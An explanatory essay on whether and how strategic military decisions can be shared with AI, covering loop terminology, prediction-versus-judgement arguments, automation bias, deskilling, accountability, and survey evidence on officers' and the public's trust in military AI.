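# Sharing strategic military decisions with AI: what the evidence shows about trust and delegation

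## Strategic decisions and the ways a machine can share in them

A strategic military decision determines whether a country uses force, for what aims and with what overall plan. Such decisions include going to war, escalating a crisis and agreeing to stop fighting. Political leaders make them with advice from senior officers and their staffs. Public argument about military artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly concerned weapons that find and strike targets, but armed forces also use AI in planning and command. There, a machine's role can range from sorting reports for a leader to giving the order itself, and a person who welcomes it in one role may refuse it in another.

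### The levels of war

Military planners divide war into three levels. The tactical level covers decisions within a fight, such as which incoming missile a ship's captain should shoot at first. At the operational level, commanders join many fights into a campaign and decide, for example, whether to capture a port before advancing on the capital. The strategic level concerns the war as a whole, including whether a cabinet should defend an ally by force. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, describes strategy in the usual military terms of ends (the objectives), ways (the approach to fighting) and means (the limited people and materiel available).

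Whether a decision is strategic does not depend on the rank of the person who makes it. A president who picks individual targets from a list is making tactical decisions. A captain who shoots down an airliner by mistake may start a strategic crisis without making a strategic decision.

The levels also differ in how well anyone can check a machine's work. A navy can test its missile defences thousands of times, and a missile's path follows known physics. Wars between states are few, and nobody can rerun one with a different decision. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares military prediction with weather forecasting. Forecasters have long records, good instruments and well-understood physical laws, yet their forecasts hold for only about a week. Human decisions are more complex, and observers see only part of what goes into them. The paper therefore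 calls for extra scrutiny of software said to predict uprisings or attacks.

### From advice to delegation

Most military AI above the tactical level takes the form of a decision-support system, software that analyses information or recommends options while a person formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Newer systems learn patterns from data. They can recognise vehicles in satellite images, combine many sources into one picture of a battlefield, and generate and rank possible courses of action. Language models can draft the briefing. Probasco and colleagues sort the tasks that governments and companies have proposed into awareness, planning and prediction. Prediction includes early warning that a country is preparing for war and estimates of a plan's chance of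 success. Armed forces use the term human-machine teaming for the wider arrangement in which people and AI systems work on a task together.

Engineers worked out how to describe such divisions of labour well before the military debate began. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. An intelligence system might do nearly all of the analysis but none of the selecting, so a single score for its autonomy would be misleading.

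Suppose a rival's warships have blockaded an island that a president has promised to defend. The president must decide by morning whether to send a naval convoy through the blockade and risk starting a war. A machine could share in that decision in at least six ways.

| Step | What the machine does | What the president still does |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing information | Combines satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages into a map of the blockade | Judges what the rival wants, thinks of responses and chooses one |
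| Forecasting | Estimates the chance that the rival fires on a convoy | Decides how far to believe the estimate and what risk the island is worth; still thinks of the responses |
| Proposing options | Lists a convoy, an airlift, sanctions and talks | Compares the options, adds any that are missing and chooses |
| Recommending one option | Ranks the list and puts the convoy first | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
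| Deciding subject to veto | Will order the convoy to sail in two hours unless the president cancels | Notices the pending order and stops it in time, or lets it stand |
| Deciding alone | Orders the convoy to sail | Nothing on the night; the president's part ended with the earlier choice to hand over the authority |

The largest difference is between a machine that recommends a decision and one that makes a decision the president can veto. If the president does not respond, the convoy stays in port under the first arrangement and sails under the second. Delegation, which means giving a machine the authority to make a decision, begins with the veto arrangement, and a machine with less authority than that is only advising.

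Advice can still shape a decision a great deal. A president who chooses among four options that software has drawn up will not choose a fifth that nobody has mentioned. Wood and colleagues list framing effects, in which the way a choice is presented influences the person choosing, among the standing concerns about decision support. Parasuraman and colleagues make the more general point that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Someone who receives a ranked list checks another party's reasoning instead of working out a response from the beginning, and checking is not always easier.

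### In, on and off the loop

Officials and campaigners usually describe human control with just three categories. A human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act until a person approves. A human is "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is "off the loop", or "out of the loop", if they have no part once the machine is running. In the blockade case, the first four steps keep the president in the loop, the veto puts the president on the loop, and a machine that decides alone leaves the president off the loop.

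The terms developed in discussions of weapons, and even there writers disagree about what they mean. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to what the US Defense Department calls semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, places semi-autonomous drones under "on the loop" instead.

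The hardware alone does not determine which term applies. The legal commentator Brian Cox, cited in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), described one system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, as its operator prefers. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can fly a whole mission under supervision. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must approve each attack, which puts the operator in the loop.

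A deeper problem with the vocabulary is that there is more than one loop. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly, but when more missiles arrive than a person can track, the sailor switches it to an automatic mode and it engages them unaided. No human is in the loop for each burst of fire. But humans still made the broader decision, because a commander authorised the gun's use and a sailor turned on the automatic mode. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, would drop the loop language for such weapons and refer to human judgement and responsibility instead.

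The directive, numbered 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and according to Horowitz its drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". But a Defense Department official says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. Horowitz worked on the text and is the better guide to it as it stood in 2025. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Horowitz makes an exception for nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promises a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use, which covers the advice behind the order as well as the order itself.

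The same ambiguity applies to strategic decisions. A leader who approves, in peacetime, a system that can later order retaliation by itself exercises judgement at the time of approval but not when the system acts. "In the loop" also covers very different amounts of human work, from a president who reads a machine-drawn map to one who signs the only plan the machine has generated.

### Four types of AI-enabled warfare

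Crossing the level of decision with the kind of oversight gives a simple grid, around which Lushenko built an experiment with US officers.

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactical decisions** | Centaur warfare: a person controls machines in a fight | Minotaur warfare: a machine directs people in a fight |
| **Strategic decisions** | Mosaic warfare: software supports strategy and people supervise it | Singleton warfare: a machine directs the strategy |

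The names "centaur" and "minotaur" come from Greek myth. A centaur has a human head and torso on a horse's body, so the human part leads. The minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body, so the label fits a system that directs where a foot patrol or a formation of jets goes and what it attacks. In mosaic warfare, algorithms might forecast an enemy's moves or identify a workable strategy, while people remain in overall charge. Lushenko also calls singleton warfare the "AI-general" type.

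The grid is useful because it separates the objection that a decision is too important for a machine from the objection that a machine has too much control over it. People easily confuse the two. The grid is also coarse, because it leaves out the operational level and its mosaic cell covers everything from analysing information to recommending a war. An officer who accepts mosaic warfare in a questionnaire may be thinking only of help with analysing information.

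### Trust, support, reliance and two ways of getting it wrong

Researchers who ask whether people will accept such systems measure several things. Trust is the willingness to use a system because one expects it to perform reliably. Lushenko defined it in 2023 as a belief that a technology will perform as expected, and in 2026 as a decision to use the technology based on that belief. This small difference matters because a questionnaire can record a belief more easily than what someone would do. Support is approval of a system's adoption. Reliance is what people do with a machine's output, rather than what they say about it.

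One officer can score high on some of these and low on others. For example, a colonel whose army is considering a system that recommends responses to a crisis might rate her support for it at four out of five, because rival armies are buying similar systems and she fears falling behind. She might rate her trust in it at two, because she has seen the software misread an exercise. In a real crisis, with twenty minutes and no other analysis, she would follow its recommendation, and an observer would record high reliance. She would still refuse if her minister proposed letting the system issue orders by itself. These responses are consistent, but her support rating alone could lead to the headline "officers back AI", and her trust rating alone to "officers distrust AI".

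People can rely on a machine too much or too little. Automation bias means following a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. In the blockade, an adviser might urge an attack because the system reports that the rival fleet is preparing to fire, even though the navy's own lookouts can see it turning for home. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output when it is right, or when one would accept the same advice from a person. An adviser shows it by dismissing a correct warning because software produced it. Lushenko sees both dangers in military users, who may defer to a system they assume is reliable or interrupt it so often that its benefits disappear.

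Calibrated trust avoids both errors by rising and falling with the system's reliability. If the software locates ships correctly nineteen times in twenty but predicts a government's intentions no better than a coin toss, a calibrated user relies heavily on the map and ignores the prediction. Someone who trusts both moderately trusts the map too little and the prediction too much. (Lushenko reports that some scholars use "calibrated trust" simply to mean trust based on expected performance.) Calibration requires a record of successes and failures, which a system for locating ships can build in a month but a system that advises on going to war may never have.

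The lack of a record also limits what experimenters can measure. They must know the right answer to show that people were wrong to follow or reject a machine's advice. Identifying an aircraft has a right answer, but deciding whether to run a blockade usually does not, even in hindsight. Researchers can still give two groups the same advice, label it as a machine's for one group and a person's for the other, and compare how many follow it. That comparison can show which source people prefer, but not whether they should have followed the advice.

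### What each kind of evidence can show

Several kinds of study provide evidence on sharing strategic decisions with AI, but each covers only part of the question, and none observes heads of government deciding on war with AI. A survey experiment randomly gives respondents different versions of a scenario, so that researchers can trace differences in answers to the version. It can present serving officers with a strategic decision, but it records only what they say, with nothing at stake. A behavioural task measures reliance directly by having people make choices with a machine's help, but the problems are usually simpler than a war and the subjects are often civilians. In a war game, people or AI models make the decisions of governments or commanders in a simulated conflict. Their moves have consequences that build on one another, but those consequences are simulated too, and the designer's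 rules shape the outcome. Field observation of staffs at work captures decisions made under real stakes and pressure, but much of that work is secret, and no one can rerun the same operation without the machine.

Much of the case for what leaders would do therefore rests on extrapolating from officers or from tactical tasks. Lushenko finds little systematic evidence on military trust in AI at the strategic level, but argues that attitudes probably transfer between levels, because senior officers have to fit tactical actions into campaigns and campaigns into strategy, and may judge AI by the same considerations throughout. However, the same article cites research in which service members distinguish AI on the battlefield from AI in the war room. Both claims can be true if officers apply the same tests at both levels but reach different conclusions. A tactical study could then show which features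 of a system matter to officers, but give a poor estimate of how far they would trust it with a decision about war.

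## Arguments for and against sharing strategic judgement with machines

Direct evidence on strategic decisions is scarce, so much of the debate about sharing them with machines still rests on argument. Some arguments concern what machines can do, and others concern how their advice affects the people who take it.

### The case for partnership

Human leaders have a poor record of deciding whether to go to war. Governments have repeatedly overestimated their chances of winning and underestimated their losses, and some have fought out of revenge, fear or frustration. In February 2022, Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overrun Ukraine quickly. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, describes this record at length but opposes AI advice on going to war.

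Supporters of partnership reason that a machine does not hold grudges, get tired or feel pressure to agree with others, so consulting one should help a leader catch some errors that like-minded advisers would miss. In the blockade example, a system could give the president a realistic estimate of the convoy's chances after an admiral has promised an easy passage. In *Computer says, “war”?*, their introduction to a collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) also report hopes that software could narrow down the possible courses of action and help commanders understand a situation.

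The other usual reasons for sharing judgement with machines are the volume of information and the need for speed. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, attributes commanders' interest in AI to the amount of information they must combine quickly, especially at the operational level. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* applies the argument about speed to strategy.

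Speed is the weaker reason for sharing strategic decisions with AI. A missile-defence crew has seconds to decide, while the president in the blockade has until morning, and many governments have weeks. Faster analysis helps a leader who spends the saved time thinking, but if both sides use it to act sooner, neither gains any time. Countering a leader's biases is a better reason, provided that the machine's errors differ from the leader's. A system trained on a government's own intelligence reports may repeat the assumptions that misled the government.

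### Prediction and judgement

The best-known argument for leaving strategy to humans comes from the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who first made it in 2020 and then at greater length in 2022. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) defines prediction as filling in missing information from the available data, and judgement as deciding how much each possible outcome is worth.

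In the blockade case, a machine can estimate the risk of war, but someone still has to judge how bad a war would be compared with losing the island. Suppose the machine estimates a 10 per cent chance that the rival fires on the convoy and starts a war. If the president cares only about breaking the blockade and avoiding war, sending the convoy makes sense when war would be less than nine times as bad as success would be good. At a 20 per cent risk, the limit falls to four times.

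Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI makes prediction cheap but does not supply judgement.
2. A machine can replace people only where it has plentiful, reliable data and where people can state their aims precisely in advance.
3. Strategic problems usually have poor data and disputed aims.
4. So machines will not replace people in strategy, and cheaper prediction will make human judgement more valuable, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.

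Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks accordingly:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | Machines do well: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: a weapon misidentifies its target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People do better: strategy and command |

This leaves machines plenty to do, since intelligence and planning inform every strategic decision. *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of AI*, named after the military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, goes further and argues that AI cannot effectively, reliably or safely complement people even in understanding the strategic environment. That is difficult to accept as a general rule, because understanding the blockade includes knowing where the rival's ships are, and software can help to map them reliably.

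Language models are a more serious test of the argument. Goldfarb and Lindsay published both versions before ChatGPT appeared, and described the AI of the time as a prediction technology. A language model also works by prediction, estimating what text comes next, but that text can be an argument about aims. If the president asks whether the island is worth a war, a model can weigh the promise to defend it against the likely deaths and recommend an answer. Erskine and Miller object that such models only appear to deliberate, because they work by statistical inference and do not seek the truth. But the way a model produces an argument does not determine whether the argument is good, and a president can assess the reasons it gives much as she would those in an unsigned memo.

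The argument from authority is harder to rebut. Offering reasons for an aim is different from having the right to set it. Citizens gave the president that right, and they will live with the result. A machine can therefore help people think through what a country should aim for, but it cannot decide unless people give it the power to do so. Lindsay allowed for some change. In 2022, Georgia Tech quoted him asking when people would automate judgement and whether parts of it could never be automated.

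The premise about data also holds, because a model that argues well about aims still has no more past wars to learn from. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasts but not to end strategic surprise, partly because adversaries can feed it false information. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that once a machine becomes good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will change the problem. Their argument is still a good reason to doubt a machine's forecast of how a war will go, though no longer a good reason to expect that leaders will consult machines only about facts.

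### Centaurs and minotaurs

The next dispute is about who will lead when people and machines work together. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write US policy on autonomous weapons, coined the term "centaur warfighting". He argued that teams led by people would usually outperform either people or machines alone, since machines are fast and precise while people cope better with the unexpected and with moral dilemmas. His example was a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The gun can fire without supervision, but military doctrine requires a person to authorise each target to avoid hitting friendly aircraft.

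In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect machines to take over much of the directing in war while people do the physical work. They note that AI handles planning and calculation better than robots handle mud, stairs and clutter, and that AI research is advancing faster than robotics. Armies and navies still need people to clear buildings and load weapons. As fighting speeds up, machine direction may also win battles and prevent soldiers from shooting their own side. Algorithms already direct people in Amazon's warehouses, telling them what to collect and where to find it.

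The centaur idea came from chess, where for some years a person paired with a program beat any program playing alone. In the podcast discussion *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (Scharre and Sparrow, 2023), Scharre conceded that this period was over and that the human now "just gets in the way". He argued instead that a society can choose to reserve some military tasks for people even when machines perform them better, just as China and the United States have chosen to use facial recognition very differently. He also thought armed forces were adopting AI far more slowly than they claimed, and put its share of the Pentagon's budget at about 1 per cent.

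Sparrow doubts that countries will remain free to keep humans in command. If an enemy hands command to machines and starts winning, a country that refuses on principle to do the same may lose. The change could also happen without any announcement, because a machine can issue advice that has "the moral force of orders". But Sparrow also describes asking people who expected AI to outperform humans whether they would build their next submarines with no room for a crew. Few said they would, which suggests they were less confident than they sounded.

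Much of this argument does not apply at the strategic level. The weakness of robots explains why people might do physical work under a machine's direction in a warehouse or an infantry platoon, but a cabinet's work is not physical. Whether a machine would lead there depends on whether it makes better decisions and whether competition with rivals pushes governments to rely on it. Chess is a poor guide to this because its rules and its definition of victory never change. The article's examples, such as choosing ships' routes and ranking targets, are mostly tactical. Henschke nevertheless suggests in a later discussion with Lushenko and Sparrow, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, that machines are more likely to take over strategic decisions than individual decisions to kill. Sparrow calls starting a war on a machine's choice "a hard line" that nobody should cross, though he thinks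 the same competition pushes towards machine decisions about first strikes.

### Whether a machine can be a strategist

Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, has written about this question for a decade, and his emphasis has changed. In *Strategy, creativity and artificial intelligence* (2016), he expected machines to become good strategists, but not "any time soon", because they lacked creativity and motives. According to an NDU Press review (2019), a later book of his concluded that machines will make key decisions in war without human thought. In *I, Warbot* (2021), he saw machines as formidable in combat but limited in strategy. The War on the Rocks review of that book concludes that armed forces should use AI only in tactics.

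The basic argument against sharing strategic judgement with machines is that strategists must pursue something they want by inventing responses to an opponent who is also inventing. On this view, machines find patterns within set limits and have no desires of their own, so they will be good at fighting but bad at planning wars.

Later evidence has weakened the claim about creativity. In the 2023 discussion, Scharre describes programs that found new opening moves in chess and Go, some of which human players still did not fully understand. The developers of programs for the war game *StarCraft II* slowed them down so that they would have to plan ahead instead of winning through fast reactions. These programs were inventive, though they worked within fixed rules, which war lacks. A machine also needs no motives of its own to advise a president on how to reach a goal.

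A better reason to doubt that machines should share in strategic judgement is that strategy depends on being understood by the enemy. States deter one another partly by counting on human fear and restraint. Erskine and Miller describe a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which autonomous underwater vehicles escalate towards war, partly because a machine cannot tell what a warning shot means. A government might automate retaliation to make its threats more credible, but it would have to trust the machine to interpret signals like warning shots correctly.

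### How advice can decide without authority

These arguments apply even if a machine has no formal power. Erskine led a project on AI and the resort to force, funded by Australia's defence department. The project's recommendations appear in the Australian National University's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025). In their introduction to the articles from the project, Erskine and Miller write that AI could affect a decision to go to war either through automated defences that start the fighting themselves or through decision-support systems that advise leaders.

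Erskine and Miller expect leaders to use AI to assess threats and predict what adversaries will do. They worry that automation bias may lead leaders to accept wrong answers, especially when a language model sounds as if it has reflected on the question. The systems are also too complex for a leader to check. A president could therefore keep the authority to decide but, in practice, only endorse what the machine proposed. For this reason, Erskine and Miller find promises to keep a human in the loop inadequate, including the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

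The most vivid evidence for such deference comes from tactical decisions. Renic cites reporting that personnel using Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as targets, often spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to check that the target was male. They had many targets to review, whereas a cabinet considers one war at a time, usually with ministers who disagree, so it has more opportunity to question the advice. Erskine and Miller call their own forecast speculative.

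Erskine and Miller also expect different agencies to build different systems. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, so a president might receive conflicting machine recommendations in a crisis. They think this would make the problem worse, but it could help, since nobody can defer to two systems that disagree. Agreement between systems may be more dangerous, because a president who heard the same wrong answer from five agencies might take it for confirmation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which armed forces rely on similar models and so share their blind spots.

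Existing rules mostly overlook AI systems that give advice. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, does not cover decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, attribute this gap to the mistaken assumption that such systems leave human judgement intact.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Leaders can overrule bad advice only if they can recognise it. According to the deskilling argument, people keep this ability through practice, and machine advice gives leaders less practice, so the longer they rely on it, the worse they will become at judging it. Sparrow argues that a country could not simply put its generals back in charge if its machines began to lose, because the generals would have had no real wars in which to keep up their skills.

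Brittain-Hale and Soldaat make a similar case about intuition. They take from the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz the idea of *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters in it. This ability develops through education, experience and repeated independent judgement, so they argue that officers who spend their careers approving AI recommendations may reach high command without it. They propose that military academies train officers to challenge AI recommendations, write down their reasons for command decisions and work without the software.

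The paper also cites research in which people in high-stakes operations accepted 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations, even when these were demonstrably wrong. That figure is alarming if accurate, but it measures deference rather than loss of skill. To show a loss, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or compare them with others who had worked without a machine.

The argument also applies better to commanders than to heads of government. Intuition improves when people make many similar decisions and soon learn how each turned out. Officers can get some of this practice and feedback from exercises, but few presidents decide on more than a handful of wars. A president could, however, lose the habit of questioning advisers, which she relies on every week.

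Renic argues that relying on machine advice draws people's attention to the questions machines can help answer, a problem that would remain even if nobody lost any skill. Success in Ukraine might mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent country, and a percentage chance of "success" hides the choice between them. In Vietnam, American officials counted enemy dead and misjudged their opponents' will to continue. Renic suggests that a system advising NATO on Libya in 2011 would have correctly forecast a quick victory, but that forecast would not have helped governments foresee the country's later collapse.

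This is a strong objection to asking a machine only about the chance of victory, but a weaker one to using it to raise neglected questions, such as who will govern afterwards. Renic recommends giving officials time to argue about aims as well as the chance of victory, which a government could do while still using AI.

### Who answers for the decision

A state that goes to war owes its citizens and other states a justification. It may be unable to give one if a machine's output played a large part in the decision and nobody can explain how the machine reached it. A British public inquiry could reassess the government's reasons for going to war in Iraq in 2003. Sarah Logan, a contributor to the Erskine and Miller collection, points out that such inquiries depend on the documents officials produce as they deliberate, and asks what happens if AI replaces part of that process.

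Sparrow's objection would remain even if engineers found a way to explain a machine's decisions. A computer feels no regret, cannot stand trial for war crimes and cannot explain to a grieving family why their son died. In an interview about the minotaur article, Sparrow and Henschke grant that a machine can produce what looks like a reason for an order, but say it does not stand behind its words as a person does.

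A simple reply is that a leader who takes a machine's advice is responsible for the decision. Presidents already rely on intelligence they cannot verify, and citizens still blame them for bad wars. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will treat the machine as though it could carry the blame. Mitja Sienknecht, another contributor, proposes an oversight body through which designated people would accept responsibility for decisions that AI has shaped. An inquiry could then question those people, but a president could also blame them. The reply is less satisfactory when a machine acts alone, on authority that a leader gave it years earlier.

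### What the arguments predict

Several of these claims can be tested. If officers reason as Goldfarb, Lindsay and Payne do, they should trust AI less with strategic decisions than with tactical ones, which a survey could check.

If the arguments about deference and deskilling are right, people who have worked with a usually reliable system should check it less and miss more of its errors than newcomers do. They should also perform worse without it than they did before they started using it. But experience might instead teach them where the system fails, so that they catch more of its errors. Sparrow's remark about advice with the force of orders suggests also testing whether people who say they would refuse to be commanded by a machine still follow its recommendations almost every time.

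If the case for partnership is right, people with machine advice should make more accurate and less overconfident forecasts than people without it. Researchers can test this by comparing forecasts with what later happened. Henschke predicts that civilians would distrust an army they knew took its strategy from AI, even if it obeyed the laws of war. Experiments can also measure whether people blame a leader less for a disastrous war when a machine recommended it, but they can't settle the moral question of whether people should.

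## Whether officers and the public accept AI in strategic decisions

In October 2023, Lushenko, an army officer teaching at the US Army War College, ran the most direct test of whether officers trust AI less with strategy than with tactics. *AI and the future of warfare* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) reports the results of the experiment.

### Officers' trust by level of decision

The respondents were officers studying at the Army War College in Pennsylvania and the Naval War College in Rhode Island. Lushenko focused on those between the ranks of major and colonel, or the naval equivalents, because future generals and admirals will come from this group. Many had deployed to combat and made decisions about drones.

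Each officer read one randomly assigned scenario. Four scenarios described the types of warfare in Lushenko's grid: centaur, minotaur, mosaic and singleton. A fifth, the baseline, described an AI-enhanced military technology without specifying the level of decision or the kind of oversight. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and support for it, each from one to five.

They trusted singleton warfare, in which a machine directs the strategy, least of the four types. Average trust was 18.8 per cent lower than in the baseline group, compared with 10.5 per cent lower for mosaic warfare, in which software helps with strategy and people supervise it. If the baseline group had averaged 3 out of 5, singleton warfare would have scored about 2.4 and mosaic warfare about 2.7.

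Lushenko writes that officers showed more trust for mosaic warfare, but only compared with singleton warfare. They trusted it less than a technology they knew almost nothing about. So using AI to help with strategy seems to have reduced officers' trust even when people stayed in charge.

The evidence for that last point is weaker than the evidence on singleton warfare. When Lushenko compared the groups' average ratings, both falls were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce differences so large. But in estimates of how much each scenario changed the probability that an officer would trust the technology, only the effect of singleton warfare was significant.

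It is also uncertain whether human oversight made officers trust AI more in strategic decisions. Lushenko does not report how many officers read each scenario, or a direct test of mosaic against singleton warfare. If each group had 100 officers, the baseline average was 3 and ratings had a standard deviation of one point, two groups would have to differ by about 0.28 points for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Mosaic warfare (0.32 points below the baseline) and singleton warfare (0.56 below) would both differ significantly from the baseline, but the gap of 0.25 points between them would not be significant.

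The effect of the level of decision is clearer. Like singleton warfare, minotaur warfare puts a machine in charge, but only of tactics. Compared with the baseline, support was about 6.5 per cent higher for minotaur warfare and 18.3 per cent lower for singleton warfare. With the same made-up figures, that is a gap of about 0.74 points, far more than chance would normally produce. Lushenko describes the fall as significant but does not say the same of the rise. The evidence is therefore stronger that these officers objected to machine-run strategy than that they were keen on machine-run tactics.

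Lushenko connects this pattern with Payne's view that machines will make better combatants than strategists. The officers responded as that view predicts, at least when the machine was in charge. Their ratings can't show whether they had Payne's reasons in mind, since officers might also reject a machine strategist because they believe only people have the right to decide on war.

### Support without trust

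Officers' support for minotaur warfare was significantly higher than their trust in it. Lushenko calls this a misalignment and suggests two explanations. Officers may expect machine direction to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it, which senior American commanders see as the key to beating a rival of similar strength. They may also feel obliged to support minotaur warfare because the US Army and Navy are basing their plans for future fighting on it.

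Lushenko's 2026 article on officers' trust adds a reason to suspect that obligation influences their answers. Military leaders set norms that influence whether their subordinates take up a new technology, so what officers say about it may partly reflect what they think others expect. An officer could then express support out of loyalty to the service, but answer the question about trust as someone who might have to use the system.

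The officers' other answers also point to competition. Officers tended to trust military AI more if they believed that other countries' adoption of it forces the United States to follow, or that the country has a moral obligation to use such technology abroad. Officers with more education trusted it less. Those who considered military force necessary to maintain global order supported military AI more. Lushenko could assign scenarios at random but not beliefs or education, so these are correlations. More education might make officers more aware of AI's limits, as Lushenko suggests, or better-educated officers might differ in some other way.

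An average also can't show how many officers supported an AI system while distrusting it. If average support exceeds average trust by half a point, every officer might support the system slightly more than they trust it, or most might give matching answers while a few strongly support a system they strongly distrust. The difference matters to an army planning to introduce such a system, because mild doubts might fade with training, but a few officers with strong distrust might refuse to use it.

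The gap between trust and support may matter less for strategy than the attention it received suggests, because it appeared mostly for minotaur warfare, which is tactical. For singleton warfare, trust and support fell by almost the same proportion, so the experiment gives little reason to think that officers would support a machine strategist they did not trust. Lushenko nevertheless asks whether officers might support handing control of nuclear weapons to AI at the tactical level without trusting it, and calls for far more testing. That question goes well beyond the result, since an officer who approves of software directing a patrol may not approve of software that can fire a nuclear weapon.

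### Cadets and officers in other countries

Lushenko expected officers at the war colleges to be more suspicious of AI than junior officers, often called "digital natives". If so, the armed forces might only need to wait for a more trusting generation to take command. Lushenko and Sparrow examined younger attitudes in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), where they say researchers often assume that junior personnel trust AI. Lushenko cites this study, among others, to support the claim that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. If cadets also make this distinction, growing up with digital technology has not removed it.

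Cadets' opinions are weak evidence about how future generals will behave. A cadet who graduates in 2024 will need more than two decades to reach the rank at which officers advise governments on war, and by then both the officer and the technology will have changed.

Lushenko also cites *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025), a study of senior British officers, as evidence that they weigh much the same factors as Americans when they consider AI in tactical, operational and strategic decisions. But the study examines human augmentation, which means using science or technology to raise a person's physical or mental performance above normal human limits. The ethical principles it considers include necessity, dignity, informed consent and privacy. Informed consent is important if an army wants to alter a soldier's body, but it has no obvious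 meaning for a cabinet that receives a machine's forecast. The study therefore cannot confirm that British officers share the Americans' attitudes to AI in strategy.

Research on other armed forces has also focused on topics other than strategic decisions. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys from 2023 and 2025 on how acceptable students on Finland's general staff course found military AI and cyberwarfare. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025), in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, draw on a survey of Australian cadets about automation in combat. Knowing a Finnish officer's opinion of AI in cyberwarfare is not enough to infer whether that officer wants software to help decide whether to go to war.

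### The public in nine countries

Evidence about the public comes from much larger samples. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, which the polling company Ipsos ran between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal and three lethal, and in each set the AI's role ranged from supporting a human decision to acting without one.

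| Use of AI | China | Taiwan | Spain | Italy | France | US | Germany | Finland | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.50 | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.19 | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.04 | 5.08 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.47 | 5.33 | 5.20 | 5.10 | 5.08 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.02 | 4.94 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.52 | 5.36 | 5.21 | 5.14 | 5.06 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 4.98 | 4.71 |
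| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 5.41 | 5.38 | 5.22 | 5.04 | 5.03 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 4.93 | 4.67 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.12 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 4.58 | 4.45 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.98 | 5.06 | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.42 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 4.22 | 3.89 |
| **All six uses** | 5.39 | 5.30 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.97 | 4.88 | 4.83 | 4.79 | 4.61 |

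In the table, only the British rating for a system that destroys enemy units by itself averages below 4, the middle of the 1-to-7 scale (Jungherr and colleagues give the middle as 3.5). Respondents in every country rated that system lowest.

Automation alone did not bother people much. In China, Taiwan, Spain and Italy, they rated drones that jam communications slightly higher than software that recommends evacuation routes. Removing the human made more difference when the machine's task was to kill. In Germany, the average rating fell from 4.80 for machines that suggest attack options to 4.15 for machines that attack without human intervention.

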